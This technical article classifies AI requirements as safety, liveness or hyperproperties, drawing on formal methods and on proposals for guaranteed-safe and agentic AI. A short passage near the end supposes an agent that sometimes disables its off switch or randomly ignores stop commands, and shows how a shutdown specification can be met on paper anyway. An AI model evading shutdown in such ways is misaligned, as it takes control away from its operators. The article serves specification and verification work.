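# Safety, liveness and hyperproperties as a classification of AI specifications

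## Runs, requirements and three kinds of property

Formal methods is the branch of computer science in which people state requirements on programs mathematically and prove that the programs meet them. They classify requirements by what it takes to show that a system violates them. A finite piece of a single run is enough to show that a system violates a safety property, while a liveness property requires a whole infinite run. Hyperproperties are requirements on all of a system's runs taken together, so showing a violation may require comparing several runs. The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that protected inputs make no difference to what a given observer sees.

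Researchers developed this classification for concurrent programs and shared computers, but it applies to anything whose state changes over time, including AI systems. It has become useful for AI because some researchers now want to prove properties of AI systems as well as test them, and the class of a requirement determines which proof methods can work.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees about them. They criticize current practice because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

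Their alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could be used in pathogens or toxins and to accept those useful for health.

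The best evidence is a formal proof. If nobody can find one, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, failing that, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Each guarantee is about the world model and applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

An appendix to the paper defines a specification as a function ψ that assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy π and a world model m. The policy gives the system's actions for each history of observations and actions. The world model gives one or more probability distributions over what happens next for each state of the world and each action. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

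The specification is a function that scores a whole policy in a whole world, and the definition does not tie the score to any single thing the system does. Breaking the system's behaviour down into runs shows how much freedom this leaves.

### Runs, prefixes and systems

A run, or trace, is the sequence of states or events in one execution of a system. Theorists usually take runs to be infinite, since many systems have no natural end. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent a program that stops by repeating its final state forever. A prefix is a finite initial part of a run, and it is all that someone watching a live system can observe at any point.

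This section treats a system as the set of all the runs it can produce, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) do in *Hyperproperties*. That set can be very large even when the system is tiny. Wayne, in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, gives the example of a program that holds one number, which starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at random at each step, wrapping round so that it is always 0, 1 or 2. The program has infinitely many runs, so nobody can check them one by one.

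Many requirements divide all conceivable runs into good ones and bad ones. Each run passes or fails regardless of the others, and a system meets the requirement if all its runs are good. Such a single-run requirement, called a trace property in the literature, is mathematically a set of runs. Other requirements divide systems, rather than runs, into good and bad. These are hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of runs. Every single-run requirement has an equivalent hyperproperty, the collection of all systems whose runs are all good, but the term is mainly useful for requirements that no set of good runs can express.

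A policy and a world model together generate a set of runs. In each run, the world starts in some state, the policy picks an action, the world model gives a possible next state and observation, and the last two steps repeat. A guaranteed-safe specification therefore scores a set of runs along with their probabilities. It can be a single-run requirement, which scores 1 if every run is good and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't have to be. Dalrymple and colleagues say a specification may include hyperproperties and counterfactual queries about causes. They point out that reward functions, the usual way to tell a learning system what to do, typically cannot express these. They exclude scores without an upper limit, arguing that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely so that it has no reason to keep optimising.

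### A scheduling assistant

Take an AI assistant that looks after one person's calendar. Colleagues write to it to ask for meetings. It reads the calendar, offers free slots and sends out invitations. Its user has three requirements:

- The approval requirement: the assistant sends no invitation before the user approves it.
- The reply requirement: the assistant eventually answers every request.
- The privacy requirement: the slots the assistant offers do not depend on why a slot is busy.

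The three requirements belong to different classes, although they all sound like things expected of a good secretary and a product manager might well list them together.

Here is a run that breaks the approval requirement:

*a colleague asks for a meeting → the assistant reads the calendar → the assistant sends an invitation for Tuesday at 10 → the user approves Tuesday at 10 → …*

The approval arrives one event too late. By then the first three events already form a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does afterwards, including cancelling the invitation and apologising, can make the run good. Alpern and Schneider describe the "bad thing" in a safety property the same way, as something that happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards. Clarkson and Schneider give a security policy of the same form, which forbids a system from writing to the network after reading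 from a file.

The reply requirement needs a different kind of counterexample:

*a colleague asks for a meeting → the assistant reads the calendar → the assistant waits → the assistant waits → the assistant waits → …*

If this run is cut off after any number of steps, what remains is still the beginning of a good run, because the next event could be the answer. A colleague who gives up after a week has evidence only that the assistant is slow. The run violates the requirement only if the waiting goes on forever, which nobody can observe. Alpern and Schneider, who quote Cicero's "While there's life there's hope" in a footnote, define liveness by this permanent possibility of recovery.

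*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that people care about getting a result within two seconds, not "eventually", and that a requirement with a deadline is a safety property, which is violated as soon as the deadline passes without a result. A user might not notice the difference between "The assistant answers every request within an hour" and the reply requirement, but the first is a safety property and the second, which has no deadline, is a liveness property. The specification still has to require the assistant to act, because code that does nothing satisfies every safety property, at least as long as no clock appears in the specification. For example, an assistant that never sends anything never violates the approval requirement.

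To break the privacy requirement takes two runs. In both, the calendar has the same free and busy slots, and the same colleague sends the same message:

*Run A: Tuesday from 10 to 11 is busy with a dentist's appointment → a colleague asks for a slot on Tuesday morning → the assistant offers 9 and 11*

*Run B: Tuesday from 10 to 11 is busy with a job interview → a colleague asks for a slot on Tuesday morning → the assistant offers 9*

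Run B is acceptable on its own. The slot at 9 is free, and an assistant that always offered only 9 on such a morning would produce exactly this run without leaking any information. By the same reasoning, run A is also acceptable on its own. The leak arises because the same assistant produces both. If it makes no random choices, only the reason for the appointment can explain the missing 11 o'clock slot, so a colleague who knows the assistant's habits can infer something about that reason. A list of forbidden runs could not capture this problem, because neither run should be forbidden. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* similarly says that security properties of this kind cannot be captured by outlawing certain behaviours.

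Performance requirements, like secrecy requirements, can also be hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider compare two promises that a service provider might make about speed. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a single-run requirement, since one can check it by computing the mean of any given run. "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty. A run full of long delays may be acceptable if the other runs are quick enough, so one cannot judge a run on its own. The two wordings are so similar that a contract could easily contain one where the parties meant the other.

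Removing possible runs from a system can make it violate some hyperproperties, but never a single-run requirement it already met. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. Suppose a programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit. Every run of the new system was already a possible run of the old one, but the output now reveals the secret. The assistant's privacy requirement cannot be violated this way, because removing runs cannot create a mismatched pair.

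### Where the classes came from

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, introduced the distinction between safety and liveness. He began writing algorithms for several processes running at once in 1973 and quickly found how easy it was to get them wrong. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few of Lamport's algorithms were supposed to stop, so he needed something more general. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a property a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. His first example of safety was two processes sharing a message buffer, where one must never write to the buffer when it is full and the other must never read from it when it is empty.

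Those definitions were informal. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that he took both names from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems in which they meant something else, and that he defined safety rigorously in 1984. Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later and proved that every single-run requirement is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

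Noninterference has a separate origin, in military and commercial computer security. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted a simple way to say that one group of users cannot affect what another group sees. Their test runs the machine on a sequence of commands and records the output that a user in the second group receives. It then deletes every command issued by the first group, runs the remaining commands from the machine's initial state and records the output again. The two outputs must be the same for every sequence and every user in the second group. The test compares two runs, and it predates the word "hyperproperty" by a quarter of a century.

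Clarkson and Schneider (2008) introduced the word "hyperproperty" in *Hyperproperties*, a technical report expanded into a journal article in 2010. They credit McLean with earlier treating security policies as properties of sets of runs. They contributed a general theory that extends the division into safety and liveness from single runs to whole systems.

### Safety and harm

The technical sense of "safety" has no connection with harm. For an infusion pump, a medical device that delivers a drug to a patient at a controlled rate, "the pump never exceeds the maximum dose" is a safety property, and "the patient eventually gets the drug" is a liveness property. A pump that never starts satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property, and that violation can kill the patient. Alpern and Schneider also count first-come-first-served as a safety property, although a print queue that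 violates it causes annoyance at worst.

AI researchers use "safety" in both the strict and the loose sense, sometimes without saying which they mean. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote that they use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not in the strict sense of formal methods. A "safety specification" in their framework may therefore contain liveness properties and hyperproperties, and the standard tools for safety properties may not fit it. By contrast, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) presents safe reinforcement learning, the attempt to train agents by reward while keeping them out of unsafe states, as a matter of ensuring safety properties in the strict sense, defined by bad prefixes.

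### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

An engineer can prove, monitor or enforce a written requirement. Proving it means showing mathematically that the system, as the world model describes it, meets the requirement in everything it can do. Monitoring it means running a second program, a monitor, that watches runs without changing them and reports violations. Enforcing it means placing a program, an enforcer, between the system and its effects, where it can block, change or add actions so that the requirement is met.

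Lamport remarked in 1977 that the techniques for proving safety and liveness are quite different. *Reactive Safety* (2011) describes the usual methods. One proves a safety property by showing that each step of the system preserves some condition that rules the bad thing out, and a liveness property by finding a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and cannot fall forever. The two kinds of property also differ in monitoring, since a monitor can detect that a system has broken a safety property, but no finite observation can show that it has broken a liveness property. On the scheduling assistant, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as an unapproved invitation goes out. It can't report a violation for the colleague who is still waiting for a reply, however many months have passed, and if it examines one run at a time, nothing in the job-interview run will trigger an alarm.

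## Deciding which class a requirement belongs to

Classifying a requirement starts with whether a single run can violate it. If so, the requirement is a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture of the two. If not, finding a violation requires comparing runs, and the distinction between safety and liveness applies to sets of prefixes instead of single prefixes.

In the definitions below, t is an infinite run, T is a system, P is a single-run requirement, H is a hyperproperty, and m ≤ t means that the finite sequence m is a prefix of t.

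### Can one run break it?

A hyperproperty H amounts to a single-run requirement if there is a set of runs P such that H contains exactly the systems whose runs all belong to P. Two operations on systems that meet the requirement can show whether such a P exists. The first removes some of a system's runs, and the second merges several systems into one that can produce any run of any of them. If the resulting systems always meet the requirement, P exists and is the set of all runs of all acceptable systems. Otherwise, no such P exists.

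The scheduling assistant's privacy requirement can fail when two assistants that meet it are merged. An assistant that always offers 9 and 11 on that Tuesday meets the requirement, and so does one that always offers only 9. The merged assistant can produce both the dentist run and the job-interview run, and that pair is a leak. A requirement that mean response time over all runs be below one second can fail when runs are removed, because the removed runs may be the quick ones. The approval and reply requirements still hold after either operation.

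### Safety, liveness or neither

If one run can break the requirement, look for bad prefixes. P is a safety property if every run that breaks it has one:

*For every run t outside P, there is a finite prefix m ≤ t such that no run beginning with m is in P.*

P is a liveness property if there are no bad prefixes at all:

*For every finite sequence m, there is a run in P that begins with m.*

The definitions of safety and liveness are not fully symmetrical. The bad thing has to happen at a definite point in the run, but the good thing may never be complete. Alpern and Schneider give the example of starvation freedom, under which a process makes progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an endless series of events. They also rejected narrower definitions of liveness, including one by Sistla under which an acceptable run has to remain acceptable whatever finite sequence comes before it.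 The reply requirement would not count as liveness under Sistla's definition, because a run with no meeting requests or replies is acceptable on its own but not after a request that the assistant has yet to answer.

One calculation covers all the cases. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, work with the closure of P, which is the set of runs that never look hopeless: each of their prefixes is also a prefix of some run in P. The closure always includes P itself. If it adds nothing to P, then P is a safety property, because every run outside P has a prefix that no run in P shares. If the closure is the set of all runs, P is a liveness property. Anything in between is a mixture. Manolios and Trefler take their examples from Martin Rem, and these concern runs made of symbols, one of which is *a*:

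| Requirement on the run | Closure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The first symbol is *a* | The same runs | Safety |
| The first symbol is *a*, and some other symbol appears later | All runs that begin with *a* | Neither |
| *a* appears only finitely often | All runs | Liveness |
| *a* appears infinitely often | All runs | Liveness |
| No run is acceptable | No runs | Safety |
| Every run is acceptable | All runs | Both |

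The requirement that a run start with *a* and later contain a different symbol is a mixture of safety and liveness. It is not purely safety, because the run *aaa…* violates it even though every finite prefix of that run could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. It is not purely liveness, because a run that begins with *b* has a bad prefix, meaning one that no continuation can fix. Only the requirement that accepts every run is both safety and liveness, since any run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix and a liveness property has none.

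### Splitting a mixed requirement

Alpern and Schneider proved that every single-run requirement P can be split into a safety property S and a liveness property L, so that a run meets P exactly when it meets both S and L. Their proof uses topology, but the closure is all we need here.

Let S be the closure of P, and let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside S. Every run in P is in both S and L. Conversely, a run in both must be in P, because the only other runs in L are outside S. So P is the intersection of S and L. It remains to show that S is a safety property and L is a liveness property.

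S is a safety property because every run outside S has a bad prefix. Such a run has a prefix that no run in P shares, so every run with that prefix is also outside S.

L is a liveness property because every finite sequence m is the start of some run in L. If some run in P begins with m, that run is also in L. If none does, every run that begins with m is outside S and therefore in L.

Suppose the assistant provisionally holds a slot while the user decides, under the requirement "the slot stays held until the user replies". Read strictly, a run meets this requirement if the user eventually replies and the assistant holds the slot at every step before the reply, whatever happens afterwards. If the assistant releases the slot before any reply, the run can no longer meet the requirement. If the slot is still held and the user has not replied, the run can still meet it. The closure therefore contains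 the runs that meet the requirement and those in which the slot stays held forever and no reply comes. So S is the requirement "the assistant never releases the slot before a reply".

The L in the proof excludes only the endless wait. Most people would write the liveness part as "a reply eventually comes", which is slightly stronger but works just as well. The two versions differ only on runs in which the assistant releases the slot and the user never replies, and S already excludes those. Manolios and Trefler show that the proof always gives the strongest safety property S that any split of P can use, and the weakest possible L to go with it. This split is convenient because it puts as much of the requirement as possible into S, and safety properties are often easier to check.

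The word "until" is ambiguous in English. Temporal logic, a standard notation for requirements on runs, has both a strict "until" and a "weak until". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner 2025) defines the weak version so that it also accepts runs in which the first condition holds forever. With the weak version, the slot may stay held forever if no reply comes, and the whole requirement is the safety property S. The strict version requires a reply, which makes the assistant responsible for something only the user can do. The weak version therefore suits a specification writer who just wants to stop the assistant giving the slot away early.

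Alpern and Schneider also proved that a less sensible split is always available. Every single-run requirement P is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states, *a* and *b*. The first property contains P and every run that ends in *a* repeated forever, and the second contains P and every run that ends in *b* repeated forever. Both are liveness properties because any prefix can be continued with endless *a*'s to satisfy the first, or endless *b*'s to satisfy the second. No run ends in both ways, so only the runs in P satisfy both properties. Even the approval requirement, which is pure safety, splits like this. A specification may therefore not be a liveness property even if every line in it is one. It may even be impossible to meet, as with "*a* appears only finitely often" and "*a* appears infinitely often". Gordon Plotkin, whose topology Alpern and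 Schneider used in their proof, was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason.

Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to split a requirement mechanically into its safety and liveness parts when it is written as a deterministic Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The held-slot requirement needs only two states. The machine starts in a waiting state and stays there while the slot is held. When the user replies, it moves to an accepting state and stays there permanently. It has no move for an early release, so it rejects any run that contains one.

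The safety part comes from deleting every state from which the machine can't reach an accepting state and making all the remaining states accepting. The new machine accepts an endless wait but still rejects an early release. If it accepts the same runs as the original, the requirement was already a safety property. The liveness part comes from deleting the same states, leaving the others unchanged, and directing every missing move to a new accepting state that the machine never leaves. This machine accepts an early release and rejects an endless wait. Alpern and Schneider apply the same construction to total correctness, the requirement that a program with suitable input stops with the right answer. The safety part is that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and the liveness part is that it eventually stops.

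In topological terms, safety properties are closed sets and liveness properties are dense sets. The runs that share a given prefix form a basic open set, and any union of basic open sets is open. Any run in an open set therefore has a finite prefix that proves it belongs there. A closed set is the complement of an open set, so any run outside it has a finite prefix that proves this, which is the definition of safety. A dense set has a member in every non-empty open set, so it has a member that begins with any given prefix, which is the definition of liveness. The theorem is a special case of the fact that every set in a topological space is the intersection of a closed set and a dense set. Manna and Pnueli, in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, also start from closed and open sets but build a finer classification.

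### Requirements that compare runs

For hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system produce one state after another and can reset it at any time to begin a new run. At any moment the observer has collected a finite set M of finite prefixes, called an observation. A system T extends M if every prefix in M begins some run of T, and T may have any number of other runs as well. The definitions then resemble the earlier ones:

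*H is hypersafety if, for every system T outside H, there is an observation M that T extends such that no system extending M is in H.*

*H is k-safety if it is hypersafety and such an M with at most k prefixes always exists.*

*H is hyperliveness if, for every observation M, some system that extends M is in H.*

On these definitions 1-safety is the same thing as ordinary safety, and every liveness property is also hyperliveness.

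*Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2020) gives an example using a version of noninterference that requires the visible outputs of two runs to agree for as long as their visible inputs do. In one prefix, the system receives a visible input and produces a visible output at each of three steps. The other prefix has the same inputs, but the output is missing at the third step. A system that meets the requirement could produce either prefix, but a system that produces both violates it, however the two runs continue and whatever other runs the system has.

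An observation records only what a system can do. Clarkson and Schneider considered definitions under which it would also record that some behaviour is impossible, but rejected them because nobody watching a black box could see that. This is why requirements that certain runs exist tend to fall outside hypersafety, since a missing run might always appear after the next reset.

If a system meets a requirement but stops meeting it when some of its runs are removed, the requirement is not hypersafety. This is because a system that violates a hypersafety requirement must extend some bad observation M. Any larger system T that contains all the same runs also extends M, so T violates the requirement too. Passing this test does not show that a requirement is hypersafety, since the reply requirement also still holds when runs are removed and is not hypersafety.

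Clarkson and Schneider also proved the matching theorem that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety requirement and a hyperliveness requirement. The proof is the one above, with observations in place of prefixes. The hypersafety part contains every system T such that any observation of T extends to some system in H. The hyperliveness part contains H and everything outside the hypersafety part. Hypersafety requirements are again the closed sets of a topology, and hyperliveness requirements are the dense sets. Some natural requirements combine both kinds. In one of their examples, a medical information system must keep patients' records confidential and must eventually notify patients whenever someone looks at their records.

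### Clarkson and Schneider's test cases

Clarkson and Schneider classified many security policies, starting with versions of noninterference. One of these policies, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that look the same to an observer at the start keep looking the same. If two such runs later visibly differ, their prefixes up to and including the difference are enough to show the violation, so observational determinism is 2-safety. The assistant's privacy requirement is a form of observational determinism if the visible start consists of the free and busy slots and the colleague's message.

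Observational determinism also forbids harmless randomness. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to offer only 9 or both 9 and 11, it violates observational determinism even if the coin has nothing to do with the user's appointments. Generalized noninterference allows the coin toss. It requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂, the system has a run t₃ with the protected inputs of t₁ and the visible events of t₂. If the reason for the busy slot is either a dentist's appointment or a job interview, the coin-tossing assistant has four runs, one for each combination of reason and offer, so it meets the requirement.

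If we remove the run in which the reason is a job interview and the assistant offers both slots, a colleague who gets both offers can infer that the user is going to the dentist. Removing a run breaks the requirement, so generalized noninterference is not hypersafety. It is hyperliveness, because adding runs with the missing combinations can repair any finite observation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all "possibilistic" policies are hyperliveness too. These policies typically require anything an observer sees to be consistent with a large set of possible secret behaviours.

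Secret sharing gives a requirement that is hypersafety but not k-safety for any k. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must not reveal all k across its runs. In the worst case each of k runs reveals a different share, so it takes k prefixes to show a violation, and the requirement is k-safety. If the requirement instead covers every possible number of shares, any particular violation still involves only finitely many, so a finite observation can show it. But no fixed k is enough for every violation, because a system with k + 1 shares could reveal one per run. (The formula that Clarkson and Schneider print for this requirement is a union over all k, but their argument needs an intersection.) The lack of a fixed k matters for self-composition, a proof method that runs a fixed number of copies of the system side by side.

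The requirement that mean response time over all runs be below one second is hyperliveness. However slow the responses in an observation, the system may have another run with enough quick responses to bring the mean under the limit. Limits on leaked information can be hypersafety or hyperliveness. Clarkson and Schneider classify "the channel capacity is k bits", which concerns the maximum rate at which a system can leak information, as hyperliveness. They classify "the quantity of leakage over every series of experiments is less than k bits" as hypersafety. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that several other bounds on leakage are hyperliveness.

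A requirement that compares runs can also be neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. Suppose the privacy requirement also covers silence, so the assistant may not answer in one run and ignore the request forever in the other. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a policy of this form called termination-sensitive noninterference, which applies to programs that either stop with a result or run forever. If the assistant answers in the dentist run and stays silent in the job-interview run, no finite observation can establish a violation, because the same answer might still arrive. The requirement is therefore not hypersafety. It is not hyperliveness either, because once the assistant has given different answers in the two runs, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Terauchi and Aiken had called termination-sensitive noninterference "2-liveness", since two infinite runs can refute it.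 Clarkson and Schneider object that the policy has no good thing, only a bad thing that takes infinitely long to observe, and they suggest "2-infinite-safety" instead.

### Common mistakes

People can misclassify a requirement by relying on the common slogan that safety means nothing bad happens and liveness means something good does. *Classifying Properties* (Naumovich and Clarke, 2000) gives an example. "The program creates a communication socket" is a liveness property, and the good thing is the creation of the socket. "The program creates a communication socket before any disk access" is a safety property, even though creating the socket is still a good thing.

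The word "eventually" is no more reliable. "The assistant eventually answers, and it sends no unapproved invitation before then" mixes safety and liveness, and adding a deadline for the answer would make it pure safety. Some mixtures don't contain the word, such as Naumovich and Clarke's example that two events must alternate infinitely often. A finite prefix can show that one event happened twice in a row, but no prefix can show that the alternation has stopped for good. An engineer who treats this requirement as a safety property will miss a system that stalls, and one who treats it as a liveness property may prove that both events keep happening but overlook that they come in the wrong order.

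Keywords are an even less reliable guide when the requirement compares runs. HyperLTL, an extension of temporal logic, puts "for every run" and "there is a run" in front of an ordinary temporal formula. In Finkbeiner's HyperLTL version of generalized noninterference, the only temporal operator is "always", yet the requirement is hyperliveness. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a hypersafety requirement that uses "eventually". For every two runs, there must eventually be a moment when *a* holds in one but not in the other. Both may be the same run, so no system can meet this requirement, which makes it hypersafety.

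The term "temporal safety" is easy to confuse with hypersafety. Beutner and colleagues apply it to a HyperLTL formula if the part after the quantifiers ("for every run", "there is a run") is a safety property. Generalized noninterference is temporal safety in this sense, and Finkbeiner warns in a footnote that the term does not mean hypersafety.

A program can decide whether a temporal-logic formula about single runs expresses a safety property, but Beutner and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every HyperLTL formula, whether it expresses hypersafety. However, a formula expresses k-safety if it begins with k instances of "for every run", has no "there is a run", and continues with a safety property. This is because a violation gives a bad prefix of k runs side by side, which splits into k separate prefixes. Beutner and colleagues also proved that if a formula of the form "for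 all runs … there are runs …" expresses hypersafety, some equivalent formula meets this condition.

Finally, the class depends on which runs and which systems are considered. "The assistant never sends an unapproved invitation" is a safety property. If the requirement applies only to runs in which the assistant never shuts down, it becomes a liveness property, because an assistant that has sent an unapproved invitation can still meet the requirement by shutting down. Naumovich and Clarke point out this reversal for any requirement that an event never happen. Similarly, Clarkson and Schneider found that Goguen and Meseguer's original noninterference, which applies only to deterministic machines, is hypersafety if only deterministic machines are considered, but not if all systems are. Anyone who classifies a requirement should therefore state whether runs can end and whether the system can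 make random choices.

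## Where the proposed AI requirements fall

Most requirements proposed for AI systems are easy to classify once it is clear what a run contains. The difficult ones are those whose wording hides a comparison between runs, and those, such as honesty, that researchers define in different ways. As before, runs are infinite, and we assume at first that systems make no random choices.

### Approvals, budgets and stop commands

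An AI agent acts on the world through tool calls, such as sending an email, paying a bill or running a program. The requirement "no tool call without approval" generalises the scheduling assistant's approval requirement. Both are safety properties because nothing that happens later can undo an unapproved call.

Limits on scope and spending are also safety properties. The bad prefix ends with the first action outside the task, or with the payment that takes the total over the limit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that four rules about acting on a user's behalf are safety properties. The agent must keep to the user's task, keep untrusted material out of its outputs where the policy forbids it, disclose no more than the user consented to, and use delegated authority only after revalidation. The consent rule covers running totals as well as single disclosures,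 so many small disclosures can produce a bad prefix even if each would be acceptable alone.

A monthly budget is a safety property, but each run has to cover the whole month. Suppose a company gives an agent $500 a month and treats each conversation as a run. The agent's possible runs then include conversations that may never both happen, so adding up their costs does not give a monthly total.

"The system halts within n steps of a stop command" is a safety property, because a prefix in which the system is still running n steps after the command is bad. A clock outside the system should count the steps, because if a step is one action by the system, an action that lasts a week counts as one step. "The system eventually obeys a stop command" is a liveness property, like the reply requirement. It is of little use in an emergency because nobody can ever show a violation. If the system must also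 stay off until someone restarts it, the requirement is a mixture of safety and liveness, since a prefix in which the system restarts itself is bad.

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which he wrote under the name Davidad. The timer is meant to let people change course periodically without depending on a shutdown command. Its requirement, "the system halts by step N", is a safety property. His main specification, the absence of a catastrophe, is also a safety property, as long as any catastrophe becomes clear at some point in the run.

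The timer also changes the class of other requirements. If the specification covers only what happens before the timer runs out, the first N steps determine whether a run meets a requirement, so every single-run requirement becomes a safety property. For example, supplying clean water is one of the bounded tasks on Davidad's list. "The system eventually supplies clean water" is a liveness property when there is no time limit. The timer makes it a safety property, because a run that reaches step N without supplying clean water has failed.

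### Thirty properties of agent systems

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which several AI agents work together. A host agent takes a request from the user, breaks it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents and tools. Sixteen of the properties concern the host agent, and fourteen concern the life cycle of a sub-task, from creation to completion, error or cancellation.

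The properties come in six groups, but their formulas belong to only three classes. In the formulas, A means "however the run continues", E means "for some continuation", G means "at every point", F means "at some point" and X means "at the next step".

| Group | Properties | Typical formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
| Completeness | 1 | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
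| Fairness | 2 | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
| Safety | 10 | AG(p → q) | Safety |
| Transition constraints | 3 | AG(p → AX q) | Safety |
| Reachability | 2 | EF p | Hyperliveness |

The formula AG(p → AF q) requires that whenever p happens, q eventually follows. This is a liveness property because, whatever has happened so far, q can still come next. The first property on the list, that every user prompt eventually gets a response, has this form.

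The "completeness" property has the same form. It requires every prompt to lead eventually to either a plan or a clarification of what the user wants. Allegrini and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the system will find a valid plan if one exists, but their formula is much weaker than that. A host agent that responds to every prompt by clarifying the user's intent satisfies the formula without ever planning anything.

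The two "fairness" properties require every call to another agent or to a tool server to get a response eventually, and are unrelated to treating people fairly. Allegrini and colleagues treat them as an assumption that keeps the host agent from waiting forever. An engineer would rely on them when proving that the host agent answers its user, and would not try to prove them about the host agent, but they are still liveness properties in form.

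One transition constraint requires a failed sub-task with no fallback to move to a scheduled retry, an error or a cancellation. The English sentence gives no deadline, but the formula uses the operator X ("next"), so the sub-task must move at the next step. Two successive states are enough to show a violation, which makes this a safety property. With F ("eventually") in place of X, it would be a liveness property.

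These classifications consider each property separately and count every sequence of states as a possible run. Combining properties can create new bad prefixes. For example, one liveness property requires a sub-task in the "dispatching" state to eventually reach "in progress", while one safety property requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled. If a user cancels a sub-task during dispatch, the run can no longer satisfy both. The probable remedy is for the liveness property to accept cancellation as well, as Allegrini and colleagues' property for sub-tasks that have just received a fallback already does.

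### What must remain possible

The two reachability properties apply to the system's whole set of runs, not to each run separately. EF(response) requires at least one run in which the host agent replies to the user. Removing the only such run violates it, whereas removing runs never violates a single-run requirement. EF(response) is hyperliveness because, whatever an observer has seen so far, the system may also have a run with a reply. It is very weak, since a host agent that answers one prompt and ignores all others satisfies it.

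Allegrini and colleagues paraphrase the formula as "it is always possible" to reach a reply, but EF alone concerns only the start of a run. Their wording suggests AG EF(response), which requires a reply to be possible from every point the system reaches. Requirements about shutdown need this stronger form. "Operators could still shut the system down from any point" means that every prefix of every run also begins some run in which the operators shut the system down. This is also hyperliveness, because a system that can produce every conceivable run satisfies it and extends every observation.

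Whether a system meets the shutdown requirement can depend on what the runs include. An agent might sometimes disable its off switch and otherwise behave as usual. If runs include the state of the switch, a prefix in which the agent disables it has no continuation with a shutdown, so the agent violates the requirement. If runs include only the agent's visible behaviour, the same prefix also begins runs in which the agent left the switch alone and the operators used it, so the agent formally satisfies the requirement even though it sometimes disables the switch.

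An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to obey each stop command still meets the requirement that shutdown be possible from every point. To guarantee that the agent obeys, a specification writer can split the requirement in two. The first part, that operators can always issue a stop command, is hyperliveness. The second, that the system halts within n steps of every stop command, is safety.

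Requirements on averages over all runs, such as that an assistant answer 99% of questions correctly, are hyperliveness for the same reason as requirements on mean response time. A common definition of group fairness, which requires equal approval rates for two groups of applicants, is also hyperliveness.

### Robustness and fairness to individuals

An image classifier is robust if small changes to an image do not change the classifier's answer. The class of this requirement depends on whether the specification states the right answer.

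Suppose a specification names one photograph x, labels it "stop sign", and requires the network to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of x. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that a local specification like this one has a fixed reference point, so running the network once on an image shows whether that image is a counterexample. Because a single run can show a violation, the requirement is a safety property.

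Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define local robustness around x without a stated label:

*For every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).*

They call this a traditional safety property. That is right if someone has already run the network on x and written its answer into the specification. But as a requirement on networks in general, it takes two runs to violate, one on x and one on x′. Neither answer is a violation by itself, because a network may call everything near x a stop sign or everything near x a speed limit sign.

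Global robustness applies the same requirement to every pair of inputs at most ε apart. The specification can't include a fixed label for each input, because the inputs are all possible images and nobody has labelled them all. Any label is allowed for a single image, so a violation consists of two runs that give similar images different labels. Global robustness is therefore 2-safety. Other global requirements on neural networks, such as monotonicity, are also 2-safety. For example, if a higher income must never hurt a loan application, showing a violation requires comparing two applications.

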